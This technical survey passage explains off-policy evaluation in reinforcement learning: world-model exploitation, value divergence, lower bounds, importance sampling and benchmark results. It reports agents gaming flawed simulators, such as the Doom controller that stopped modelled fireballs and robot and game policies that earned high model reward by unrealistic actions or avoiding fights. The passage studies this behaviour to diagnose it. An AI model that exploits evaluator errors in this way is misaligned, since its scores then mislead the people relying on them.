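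The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and its definition of a reversal includes harmless ones of any size. The paper therefore also calculates how accurate a model must be to rule out reversals above a given size. The faulty road model puts fast driving 0.60 ahead when it is really 3.70 behind. To rule out any reversal in which the predicted and true gaps both exceed 0.60, each row of the model's table would have to be within about 0.6 percentage points of the truth. With a discount of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the requirement would be more than a hundred times stricter.

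### The monsters that didn't fire

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, researchers had written about policies "exploiting" models since at least the 1990s, but the phrase "model exploitation" became common only after *World Models* and a 2019 paper.

Ha and Schmidhuber used a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. They recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They trained a controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model, using an evolutionary algorithm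 that kept the versions that survived longest there.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing in some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, certain movements made it vanish. These movements don't have those effects in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that the controller reached states unlike those in the random games, and the model was wrong about these states. They added that the controller received the predicting network's internal state as an input, which made it easier to find movements that manipulated the predictions.

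Their fix was to make the model more random. The predicting network produces a probability distribution over next images, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how widely the simulation samples from it. A trick that relies on one precise prediction then works less reliably. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
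|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model played the real game no better than chance. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at a temperature of 0.10, the model had so little randomness that its monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Almost any policy would therefore have scored close to 2,100 in the model, without a clever trick.

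The fix worked well at a temperature of 1.15, where the controller did better in the real game than in the noisier model. But more randomness also makes the model harder to learn in, and by 1.30 the real score had dropped. Someone without access to the real game would not have known which temperature to choose, because the scores inside the model were highest at 0.10. Ha and Schmidhuber thought that random play was enough only for simple tasks, and that harder ones would require collecting new data as the policy improved.

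### Exploitation in newer world models

World models have improved a great deal since 2018. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes Dreamer 4, which trains a Minecraft player inside a video model learned largely from existing recordings. But according to the same survey, a simulator that isn't updated fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits.

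Exploitation still occurs in models that predict camera images for robots. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a policy for a humanoid robot learned to move its hand into a lifting pose, and the box in the model then jumped into its grasp. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot and used the recordings to correct the model. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports several training runs in which robot policies partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned a high reward in the model. Other policies improved, and the paper concludes that an imperfect model can be useful as long as its false predictions don't dominate the training. It recommends using real trials to decide when to stop training early.

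The most detailed measurements of such a collapse come from Kieto's battle game. The model predicted about the right number of destroyed towers on its own training data, but 1.79 times the real number on the final policy's games. Policies trained inside the model in 1,400-step episodes repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within a few updates. None of the quantities Kieto measured inside the model followed this fall, and the correlation between reward in the model and real wins was only 0.23.

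In the real games, kills and deaths fell along with wins because the policy was learning to avoid fights. The model overvalued gathering experience safely, and the reward included a penalty for dying, so avoiding fights looked like good play.

Kieto stopped the collapses by removing the penalty and keeping the policy close to the best one so far in real games. To measure how much the model's errors mattered, Kieto also trained policies in the same way inside two frozen models, one from before and one from after retraining on the policy's own games. The starting policy won 53 percent of real games. Policies trained in the earlier model won 49 percent, and those trained in the retrained model won 58 percent. These figures come from two runs per model, against a single opponent and from only one of the game's two sides. No policy has won from the other side, including the opponent when it plays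 against itself.

This evidence doesn't settle whether larger models are less prone to exploitation. Kieto's model has only 0.66 million parameters, fewer than the predicting network that Ha and Schmidhuber used. The robot cases show that exploitation can occur in modern video models, but not whether it becomes rarer as they grow. A larger model may well make smaller errors, which would help with policies close to those in its data. But if the extra capacity mainly improves predictions for common situations, a policy search can still exploit errors in rare ones.

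## Why can a value function trained on old data diverge or overestimate?

One can also judge a new policy without a world model, by learning its value function from the old policy's records. Averaging the recorded returns would give the old policy's value, so most algorithms turn the Bellman equation into a training rule instead. They take one recorded step at a time, with its state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next state $s'$, and move the estimate $Q(s,a)$ a little way towards

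$$r + \gamma\,Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

where $\pi(s')$ is the action that the target policy would take in the next state. The reward and the next state come from the record, but $Q(s', \pi(s'))$ is the model's own current estimate. Training one estimate towards another in this way is *bootstrapping*, and fitted Q evaluation, a standard method of off-policy evaluation, relies on it.

Bootstrapping can use data from any policy because it uses the target policy only to choose the next action, but the data may not contain that action.

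### A guess that training never corrects

Suppose we use the careful driver's records to judge the fast driver. A typical record shows a careful step at the centre, a reward of 1, and the car still at the centre. The fast driver would now drive fast, so the update moves $Q(\text{centre}, \text{careful})$ towards $1 + 0.9\,Q(\text{centre}, \text{fast})$. But the records contain no fast step at the centre, so no update compares $Q(\text{centre}, \text{fast})$ with a real outcome. This estimate keeps its initial value if Q is stored in a table, and shifts as a side effect of fitting the other estimates if Q is a neural network.

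Call this guess $g$. Training copies it into all the other estimates on the road, and if $g$ stays fixed, they settle at

$$Q(\text{edge}) = 1 + 0.45\,g, \qquad Q(\text{centre}, \text{careful}) = 1.009 + 0.895\,g.$$

If $g$ were 5.92, the true value, these estimates would be correct too. If $g$ were 15, which is more than any driver could earn on this road, a careful step at the centre would seem to be worth 14.4 instead of 6.3. Yet the estimates would match their training targets on average as well as the correct ones do, so the training error wouldn't reveal the problem.

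An algorithm that looks for the best policy, such as *Q-learning*, uses the highest estimate in the next state instead of the estimate for a given policy's action. High and low guesses therefore have different effects. The true value of one fast step followed by the best possible driving is 8.70. If $g$ is 5, careful driving soon looks better, its estimate settles at the correct 9.61, and the low guess has no effect. If $g$ is 15, the algorithm uses 15 in its updates and learns to drive fast.

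Overestimation also occurs when the errors average zero. Suppose each state has ten equally good actions, and their estimates have the same kind of random error as the policy scores in the previous section. The highest of the ten estimates is again about 1.5 too high. Here, though, that excess goes into the estimates for earlier states, and taking the highest of those adds another 1.5. With a discount of 0.9, the total excess builds up to about 14.

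### Agents that learned from another agent's data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem *extrapolation error*, a term Islam and colleagues credit them with coining. It means unrealistic value estimates for state-action pairs that are absent or rare in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues give three causes: the data may contain nothing similar to the action, they may contain too few examples of what follows it, or training may give too little weight to the cases that matter for the current policy. Reweighting can help with the third, but not if the data lack those cases altogether.

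When values are stored in a table, Q-learning on a fixed dataset provably converges to the correct values for a different problem. In that problem, next states follow the frequencies in the data, and every unrecorded action ends the episode with a reward equal to that action's initial value estimate. In the road example, that reward is $g$.

Their experiments used a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. The algorithm, DDPG, trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions with high estimates. In each experiment, one agent controlled the robot and a second agent learned only from the first one's data:

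| Source of the data | What happened to the second agent |
|---|---|
| Everything the first agent did during a million steps of training, with a lot of random variation in its actions | Unstable value estimates and poor performance |
| The first agent's experience as it came in, with both agents learning from the same data | Diverging value estimates and worse performance than the first agent in every trial |
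| A million steps by a fully trained agent | Rapidly diverging value estimates and a failure to learn |

The second experiment is the most informative, because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. They differed mainly in that only the first agent tried out its own choices. If it overestimated an action, it tended to take that action, saw the poor result and corrected the estimate. The second agent's overestimates stayed uncorrected. In the third experiment, the data contained only expert behaviour, but the second agent soon preferred actions that the expert never took, because it overestimated their value.

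Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that many algorithms thought to learn from any policy's data had worked because their data came from recent versions of the policy being trained. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) later tested existing algorithms on several Atari games, using data from a single policy. They did worse than both that policy and an agent that collected its own data. The best performers also had stable value estimates, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

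### How an estimate can grow without limit

With a fixed $g$, the estimates on the road are wrong but finite. But in a network, raising one estimate can also raise the guess it is based on. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates this with two states. State A leads to state B, and all rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. The model has a single parameter $w$ and estimates the value of A as $w$ and the value of B as $2w$, so it is correct when $w = 0$.

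Suppose the usable records contain only steps from A to B. This can happen if the behaviour policy always takes an action in B that the target policy would never take, so that those steps can't be used to evaluate the target policy. With a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, each update gives

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0 + 0.9 \times 2w - w) = 1.08\,w.$$

If $w$ starts at 10, the training target for A is 18, so the update raises $w$ to 10.8. The update also raises B's estimate from 20 to 21.6, which raises A's target to 19.4. The gap between A's estimate and its target therefore grows from 8 to 8.6. After 100 updates, $w$ is about 2,200 times its starting value. A smaller step size only slows this growth. With a discount of 0.9, the estimate grows without limit whenever B's estimate is more than 1.11 times A's.

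### Why the target policy's own states prevent this

Now suppose that B leads back to A and the data come from the target policy itself. That policy visits A and B equally often, so each update at A comes with one at B. The estimate for B is $2w$ and its training target is $0.9w$. B's estimate changes twice as fast as $w$, so the update changes $w$ by $0.1 \times 2 \times (0.9w - 2w) = -0.22w$, which multiplies it by 0.78. Each pair of updates multiplies $w$ by $1.08 \times 0.78 \approx 0.84$, so $w$ shrinks towards the correct value of 0. The data don't have to match the target policy exactly. With three updates at A for every one at B, $w$ still shrinks, but with four it grows.

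A Bellman update replaces the error at each state with the average error at the next state, multiplied by the discount (0.9 here). In the long run, the states a policy moves to have the same distribution as the states it is in. If we weight states by how often the target policy visits them, the root-mean-square error is therefore the same over the next states as over the current ones, and the update multiplies it by at most 0.9. Fitting a linear model to the updated values with the same weights doesn't increase the error, provided the model can represent the true values. In the example with only A in the data, the error was $w$ at A and $2w$ at the next state, so the update multiplied the error at A by $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$.

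Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved that linear models converge if the states come from the policy's own trajectory. Their conference paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, shows that even when a linear model can't represent the true values, one-step updates with a discount of 0.9 converge to an error at most ten times that of the best possible fit. With any other way of sampling states, these updates diverge for some combination of problem and linear model.

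### The deadly triad

For $w$ to grow, one parameter must affect the estimates of several states (function approximation), each update must rely on another estimate (bootstrapping), and the data must come from a different policy (off-policy data). Sutton and Barto named this combination the *deadly triad*, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) explains.

Removing any one of the three conditions stops the growth. If A and B had separate numbers in a table, A's estimate would settle at 0.9 times B's, which could be wrong but would stay finite. If the updates used the actual return of 0 instead of an estimate, each update would multiply $w$ by 0.9. With the target policy's own data, $w$ shrinks, as we saw. *Off-policy methods with approximation*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general rule that any two of the three conditions are safe together. The rule has exceptions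 for nonlinear models. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear model that diverges even on the policy's own trajectory, though they called it somewhat contrived and left open whether ordinary neural networks could do the same.

Ordinary training can't diverge this way if each step reduces a fixed measure of error. The 2024 overview *Reinforcement Learning* attributes the divergence to bootstrapping generally having no such measure, since each update also changes the training targets. According to *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015), one early method for avoiding divergence directly reduces the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation, but it often learns slowly and needs two independent samples of what follows the same state. Another method handles off-policy data better, but its computation per step grows with the square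 of the number of parameters.

Deep Q-networks, which learned to play Atari games, meet all three conditions, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they can diverge. They reduce the risk by computing training targets with an older copy of the network and updating that copy only occasionally. This would not prevent divergence in the example with A and B. If training fully fits the old copy's targets each time, $w$ becomes 1.8 times as large with every new copy. DDPG also uses an old copy, and its estimates still diverged in the hopping experiments.

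In practice, large networks often behave better than the example suggests. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) describes "soft divergence", in which estimates become unrealistic but don't grow for ever. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) analysed when an update to a deep network shrinks the largest error in its estimates, and used the results to design an algorithm that trained stably on standard simulated robots without an old copy of the network. Stable estimates can still be wrong, as the value of 14.4 for a careful step was.

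### When no algorithm can find the answer

Sometimes the data don't contain enough information to determine a policy's value, however one trains the model. Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020) give a small example in *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting*. State A leads to state B with no reward, and B repeats forever with an unknown reward $r$ at each step. With a discount of 0.9, B has value $10r$ and A has value $9r$. A model that estimates B as $\theta$ and A as $0.9\,\theta$ can represent these values exactly, with $\theta = 10r$.

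If someone could measure the value of A, $\theta$ would follow immediately. But the records show only that A leads to B with a reward of 0, and for these records the Bellman equation becomes

$$0.9\,\theta = 0 + 0.9\,\theta,$$

which is true for every $\theta$. Even an infinite number of such records would not help.

In that example, the records contain no trace of $r$. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, constructed a problem where the records do contain the necessary information, but far too faintly. The problem lasts $H$ steps, and the model describes each state and action by $d$ numbers, called features. They assumed that for every policy, the true values are a weighted sum of the features, and that the records cover all the features as evenly as possible. These assumptions would be enough for ordinary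 regression, but they proved that any algorithm would need roughly $(d/2)^H$ records to estimate a policy's value reliably.

Suppose, for example, that a problem has 20 features and ten steps. At each step, the records lack one state, whose features make its value $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times that of the recorded states. Any error in the estimates for the recorded states grows by the same factor, and the estimates one step earlier build on the result, so errors grow 100,000-fold over ten steps. Each recorded reward at the last step is +1 or −1, and the average is either 0 or 0.00001. The policy's value is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and telling them apart takes about ten billion records.

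Wang and colleagues describe two conditions under which far fewer records are enough. One is that the data are close to what the target policy would produce. The other is *completeness*, which means that the model can represent the result of putting any value function it can represent into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The model with estimates $w$ and $2w$ does not meet this condition. If B leads back to A, the update turns these estimates into $1.8w$ and $0.9w$, and no single parameter value gives both.

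### Good coverage can also fail

Wang and colleagues' records are missing the state that matters most at each step, but covering every state wouldn't solve the problem in general. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (the lead author is a different Foster). In their counterexample, the data cover every state and action that any policy can reach, with a density ratio of at most 16. The model has only two candidate value functions, and one of them is exactly right for every policy.

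The problem involves a single choice. A safe action is worth three eighths of the top prize. A risky action leads to one of a hidden group of intermediate states, and each of these leads either to the top prize or to nothing. The other intermediate states are out of reach of every policy, and lead either to a state whose reward isn't in the data or to nothing. The records cover all the intermediate states equally, without showing which are in the hidden group. There are two versions of the problem:

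| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a state in the group leads to the prize | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that a state outside the group leads to the state with the unseen reward | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of all records from intermediate states that lead to the prize | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share that lead to the state with the unseen reward | 3/8 | 3/8 |

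The safe action is better in version 1 and the risky one in version 2, but both versions produce the same overall frequencies in the records. Telling them apart requires seeing the same intermediate state several times. For example, a state that has led to the prize once must be in the hidden group, so its other records show how often states in that group lead to the prize. Foster and colleagues proved that the number of records needed must grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. The earlier guarantee for tables also required more records for more states, and function approximation was supposed to remove that requirement.

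The difficulty comes from states in the data that no policy can reach, which Foster and colleagues call *over-coverage*. A second theorem covers data that real policies could have produced, for which the required number of records grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the density ratio or the effective horizon.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often practical problems are this hard. Foster and colleagues' example also depends on actions having random outcomes. If every action had a fixed outcome, an existing algorithm would need only good data coverage and a model that can represent the true values.

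### Do more data and larger networks help?

A larger network can represent more value functions, perhaps including the true one, but this doesn't ensure completeness. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out that a richer model can violate completeness more severely. In the example with A and B, a model that can represent only the true values, 0 and 0, is complete because the Bellman update leaves them unchanged. Adding the parameter $w$ makes the model richer but incomplete.

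Park, Frans and colleagues ran the largest experiment discussed here in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025). They generated up to a billion recorded steps for each of four simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. They also made the problem easier than in practice by giving the algorithms exact states instead of images, ensuring the data had good coverage, and removing goals that might require skills beyond the data. Several of the four standard methods they tested still stopped improving well short of full success, and all four failed completely on the hardest task, which involved moving eight cubes.

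Park and colleagues then trained one of the better methods with networks of up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the original size. This helped somewhat on some tasks, but performance often levelled off and sometimes fell. They acknowledge that even larger networks might do better, but training the largest ones already took eight days.

They attribute this to errors that build up over many rounds of bootstrapping. They tested the explanation on a simulated combination lock with between 256 and 4,096 positions. At each position, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. One algorithm updated its estimates using the next step, as in the examples above. Another added up the rewards from 64 recorded steps before using an estimate, which requires far fewer rounds of bootstrapping. Both matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step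 algorithm's estimates were much further from the true values, and these errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower learning helped little.

The data for the lock covered every state and action evenly, so missing data can't explain this result. The result shows that bootstrapping can fail over long horizons even with good data, but it doesn't measure how much a mismatch between policies would add to the error.

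Using rewards from several steps also improved results on many of the robot tasks. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, also chooses intermediate goals and then actions to reach them. It estimates values for the behaviour policy and picks the best of several goals that this policy might pursue. Only SHARSA and a variant of it made real progress on all four tasks, and neither mastered them all.

When the two policies differ, using longer stretches of recorded rewards can bias the value estimate, because the behaviour policy chose the actions in those stretches. On the road, a one-step update from the careful driver's records passes on about 90 percent of any error in $g$, while a ten-step update passes on only 33 percent. But even if $g$ is exactly right at 5.92, the ten-step update gives the centre a value of 8.39, which is the value of driving carefully for ten steps and then driving fast.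 SHARSA and similar methods assume that short stretches of the recorded behaviour are already nearly optimal. Here the fast driver is worse than the careful one, so a ten-step update hides most of the danger of driving fast.

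## Can old data be reweighted to represent a new policy?

Old data can sometimes be reweighted to represent a new policy. Giving more weight to the old policy's trajectories that resemble what the new policy would have produced moves the average return towards the new policy's value. This method uses only recorded returns, so it needs neither a world model nor bootstrapping. But when trajectories are long, very few of them may keep any weight.

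### Weighting whole trajectories

A trajectory's probability depends partly on the policy and partly on the environment. Under the behaviour policy $b$, it is

$$p_b(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\, b(a_0 \mid s_0)\, P(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\, b(a_1 \mid s_1)\, P(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1) \cdots$$

The target policy $\pi$ has the same formula with $\pi$ in place of $b$. Dividing one by the other cancels the starting state and all the transition probabilities:

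$$w(\tau) = \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_b(\tau)} = \frac{\pi(a_0 \mid s_0)}{b(a_0 \mid s_0)} \times \frac{\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)}{b(a_1 \mid s_1)} \times \cdots$$

The target policy's value is the sum of $p_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau)$ over all trajectories, which equals the sum of $p_b(\tau)\,w(\tau)\,G(\tau)$. *Importance sampling* therefore estimates this value by multiplying each recorded return by its weight and averaging the results. It requires knowing how likely each driver was to choose the recorded actions, but nothing about the road.

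The estimate is right on average, but it can be far off for any one dataset. Suppose that each of 20 steps offers two actions, the behaviour policy picks between them at random, and the target policy always takes the same one. A trajectory that matches the target policy at every step has weight $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, and every other trajectory has weight 0. On average, one trajectory in $2^{20}$ matches. In a dataset of $2^{20}$ trajectories, there is a 37 percent chance that none matches, in which case the estimate is 0. If two match, the estimate is twice their average return.

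The *effective sample size* measures how many equally weighted trajectories would be about as informative as the weighted ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_n)^2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \cdots + w_n^2}.$$

The effective sample size is $n$ if all weights are equal and 1 if one trajectory has all the weight. In the example, it is the number of matching trajectories, about ten out of ten million records.

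Smaller differences between policies also compound over many steps. If the target policy takes one of the actions with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8, and the average squared weight grows by 4 percent per step. The effective sample size is about 46 percent of the number of records after 20 steps, 2 percent after 100 steps, and 0.04 percent after 200. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) named this exponential growth the "curse of horizon".

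One improvement is to weight each reward only by the actions up to that point, since later actions can't affect it. In the coin-toss example, half of the trajectories then contribute to the estimate of the first reward, a quarter to the second, and only about one in a million to the twentieth. Discounting doesn't solve this. The average squared weight doubles with every step, while a discount of 0.9 multiplies the squared reward by 0.81, so later rewards add more and more noise.

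### Dividing by the total weight

Another common change is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. If two trajectories match, the estimate is then their average return. This *self-normalised* version is usually much less noisy, but it is biased. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that record's return, which on average is the value of the behaviour policy. The bias disappears as the number of records grows, but can remain large while the effective sample size is small.

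The trade is usually worth making. According to Liu, Tang and colleagues, earlier work often found that self-normalised weights applied reward by reward did best among these variants. Voloshin, Le and colleagues found the same when they compared four versions of importance sampling in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

### Actions that the data lack

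Reweighting cannot make the careful driver's records represent the fast driver. Every recorded trip begins with a careful step at the centre, which the fast driver would never take, so every trip gets a weight of 0. Ordinary importance sampling therefore estimates the fast driver's value as 0, and the self-normalised version is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

The problem is harder to notice when the policies overlap. Suppose a new driver would drive fast on half of the steps at the centre, and we want to estimate only the first reward, whose true average is 1.1. Each careful trip has a weight of 0.5. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size equals the number of records, which is its maximum. But the self-normalised estimate is 1, the careful driver's reward. We can detect the error from the average weight, which is 0.5 here but should be close to 1 when the data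 cover the target policy's actions.

New treatments and new products create this problem by definition. Nam, Chandak and Brunskill (2024), in *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions*, give the example of educational software with new hint messages. They run the new policy for a short time, then use full-length records of older policies to predict its long-term result from the states it reaches. This requires the old records to include similar early trajectories and the rewards to depend only on the states.

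### Weighting states instead of trajectories

A driver's value depends only on how often the driver is in each state and what happens there, not on the order of events. One can therefore weight single steps instead of whole trips. Suppose the records come from a driver who tosses a coin at every centre step to decide whether to drive fast. The discounted shares of time are:

| State and action | Coin-tossing driver | Fast driver | Ratio |
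|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, fast | 28.3% | 40.2% | 1.42 |
| Centre, careful | 28.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Edge, either | 7.9% | 10.9% | 1.38 |
| Ditch, either | 35.5% | 48.9% | 1.38 |

If we multiply each recorded reward by its ratio, average the results using these shares, and multiply by 10 (the discounted number of steps), we get 5.92, the fast driver's true value. No ratio exceeds 1.42, whereas a trip with ten fast steps at the centre and no careful ones would have a trajectory weight of 1,024.

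The ratios in the table come from the full description of the road, which the person judging the policy doesn't have. Liu, Tang and colleagues showed how to estimate them from the records. Write $w(s)$ for the density ratio in state $s$. Then for every state $s'$,

$$w(s')\,d^b(s') = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} d^b(s)\,b(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)\;w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)}.$$

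The left side is the target policy's share of time in $s'$. The right side adds the contributions from starting there and from arriving from another state. For example, a driver can reach the edge only by sliding there on a fast step from the centre. These slides make up 8.5 percent of the coin-tossing driver's time, so the fast driver's share of time at the edge is $0.9 \times 0.085 \times 1.42$, or 10.9 percent.

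We can estimate everything in this equation except $w$ from the records. With three states, we can solve for $w$ directly. With camera images, two records almost never lead to the same next image, so we can't check the equation state by state. Liu, Tang and colleagues multiply both sides by a test function and sum over all states. They then look for the $w$ that minimizes the largest disagreement across test functions, because the correct $w$ makes the two sides agree for every test function.

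They proved that the worst disagreement bounds the error in the policy's average reward, provided the test functions include the policy's true value function. That function is unknown, so users must use a broad class of test functions. The method also requires the behaviour policy to visit every state that the target policy visits.

One of their tests simulated a taxi carrying passengers around a grid, with 2,000 possible states. The new method was nearly as accurate as running the target policy, and it improved with longer trajectories while the older methods got worse. But the two policies were closely related, since the target policy had trained for 1,000 rounds and the behaviour policy mixed it with a version from round 950. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues note that state ratios can vary as much as trajectory weights in the worst case, though they often vary much less.

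*DualDICE* (2019) removes the need to know the behaviour policy's action probabilities. It trains a function $\nu(s,a)$ and calculates

$$x(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s',a')\big],$$

where $a'$ is the target policy's action in the next state. This is the Bellman equation with $x$ as the reward, so $\nu$ is the target policy's value function for that reward. Its starting value, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is therefore the average of $x$ over the target policy's visits. *DualDICE* minimises

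$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[x^2\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s_0,a_0)\big],$$

and each state and action contributes $\tfrac12\,d^b x^2 - d^\pi x$ to this. The minimum is at $x = d^\pi/d^b$, which is the ratio we want. If the target policy takes an action that the data lack, $d^b$ is 0 there, and a larger $x$ always lowers the total, so no minimum exists.

All these state ratios depend on the Markov property, which trajectory weights don't need. *Learning Models and Evaluating Policies with Offline Off-Policy Data under Partial Observability* (Chaudhari, Thomas and da Silva, 2023) gives an example in which two states look the same in the log. The same recorded action earns 10 if one policy collected the data and −10 if another did, because the policies reach different hidden states. The paper's solution is to fit a world model to the log with trajectory weights, so that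 the hidden states appear as often as they would under the target policy. This works only if the behaviour policy chose its actions using only information in the log. In the earlier example of a driver who sees ice that the log omits, weighting would still give the wrong value of 8.63.

### Learning a value and correcting it

*Fitted Q evaluation* does without weights. It turns the bootstrapping described in the previous section into a series of ordinary regressions. Starting from $Q_0 = 0$, each round fits a new function to the records by minimising

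$$\sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \Big[\,Q_k(s,a) - \big(r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\,Q_{k-1}(s',a')\big)\Big]^2.$$

With plenty of records from the coin-tossing driver, the fast driver's estimated value at the centre is 1.20 after one round, 5.38 after ten and 5.87 after twenty.

Each round adds some fitting error. *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound that gives less weight to errors from earlier rounds. With a discount of 0.9, the final error is at most about ten times the error of a single round. This bound applies to the largest error over all states and actions, but regression only keeps the average error over the records small. Fitted Q evaluation therefore needs data on the target policy's states and actions, and a model that can represent the result of each update (the completeness condition). The paper also extends the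 method to estimate the whole distribution of returns, which matters if a policy does well on average but occasionally does very badly.

*Doubly robust* estimators start from such a learned value and use importance weights to correct it:

$$\hat V(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^t\, w_{0:t}\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\,\big],$$

where $w_{0:t}$ is the product of the action ratios up to step $t$. The bracket compares what happened with what the value function predicted. If the value function is right, the brackets average zero, so wrong weights do no harm. If the weights are right, the correction removes the error of a wrong value function on average.

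For example, the faulty world model from earlier, in which a car at the edge nearly always recovers, gives the fast driver a value of 10.56. In the coin-tossing driver's records, steps at the edge turn out 4.28 worse on average than the model predicts. The fast driver makes 1.09 discounted visits to the edge, so the average correction is −4.65 and the corrected value is 5.92.

The correction can still be noisy, because the trajectory weights multiply a bracket that is about 0.5 if the car recovers and −9.0 if it falls into the ditch. A better value function would leave less to correct. If we have to guess the behaviour policy's probabilities and the value function is also wrong, neither half of the guarantee applies.

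### What the benchmarks found

Voloshin and colleagues ran thousands of experiments with 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, with trajectories of between 2 and 1,000 steps. They ran each target policy 10,000 times to find its true value, then counted how often each estimator came within 10 percent of the best one's performance:

| Estimator | Near the best | Where they recommend it |
|---|---|---|
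| MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation | 30.0% | Models that fit the problem badly |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 23.7% | Very different policies, random outcomes |
| State ratios (Liu, Tang and colleagues) | 19.0% | Long trajectories, similar policies |
| MAGIC with Q(λ) | 17.3% | Models that fit the problem badly, ample computing power |
| Q(λ) | 15.0% | Moderately different policies, ample computing power |
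| Self-normalised weights, reward by reward | 4.7% | Short trajectories, similar policies |

Q(λ) extends fitted Q evaluation to longer stretches of recorded rewards, and MAGIC combines doubly robust estimates with purely learned ones.

No method was consistently best, and even the most successful one was near the top in fewer than a third of the conditions. Doubly robust methods did not generally beat the others, contrary to common belief. When the policies differed a lot and data were scarce, learned values alone tended to do better, but the doubly robust methods caught up as the data grew. When the environment hid part of the state, methods that combined reweighting with learned values did much better than learned values alone.

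*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu et al., 2021) introduced harder control tasks. According to *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb et al., 2025), the benchmark showed that state-ratio methods did poorly on tasks with many state and action variables, unless the behaviour policy was a noisy version of the target policy. This fits the taxi result, where the two policies were nearly the same.

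### Building new trajectories from short pieces

Goli and colleagues propose STITCH-OPE, which generates trajectories for the target policy with a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise from examples and can then turn pure noise into new ones. They train it on short stretches of recorded behaviour, usually eight steps long. To evaluate a policy, they generate one stretch, start the next from its last state, and continue until they have a full trajectory. A second network estimates the rewards.

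Without guidance, the diffusion model would imitate the behaviour policy. Goli and colleagues therefore push each stretch towards actions that the target policy favours and away from those that the behaviour policy favours while the model removes the noise. Together, the two pushes play the same role as the ratio $\pi/b$ in importance sampling. In theory both should be equally strong, but that can produce physically impossible movements, so Goli and colleagues made the second push half as strong for the simulated robots.

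Predicting short stretches lets errors build up less than predicting one step at a time, and short stretches are easier to recombine than whole trajectories. Goli and colleagues also prove an error bound that grows exponentially with the length of a stretch rather than the length of the whole trajectory. If the target policy is never more than twice as likely as the behaviour policy to take an action, the exponential factor is $2^8 = 256$ for an eight-step stretch, compared with $2^{768}$ for one of their robot trajectories.

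They tested the method on three simulated robots and two simpler control tasks. Each robot had ten target policies of varying skill, taken from the 2021 benchmark. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true values, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation:

| Estimator | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Pendulum | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.17 | 0.41 | −0.03 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
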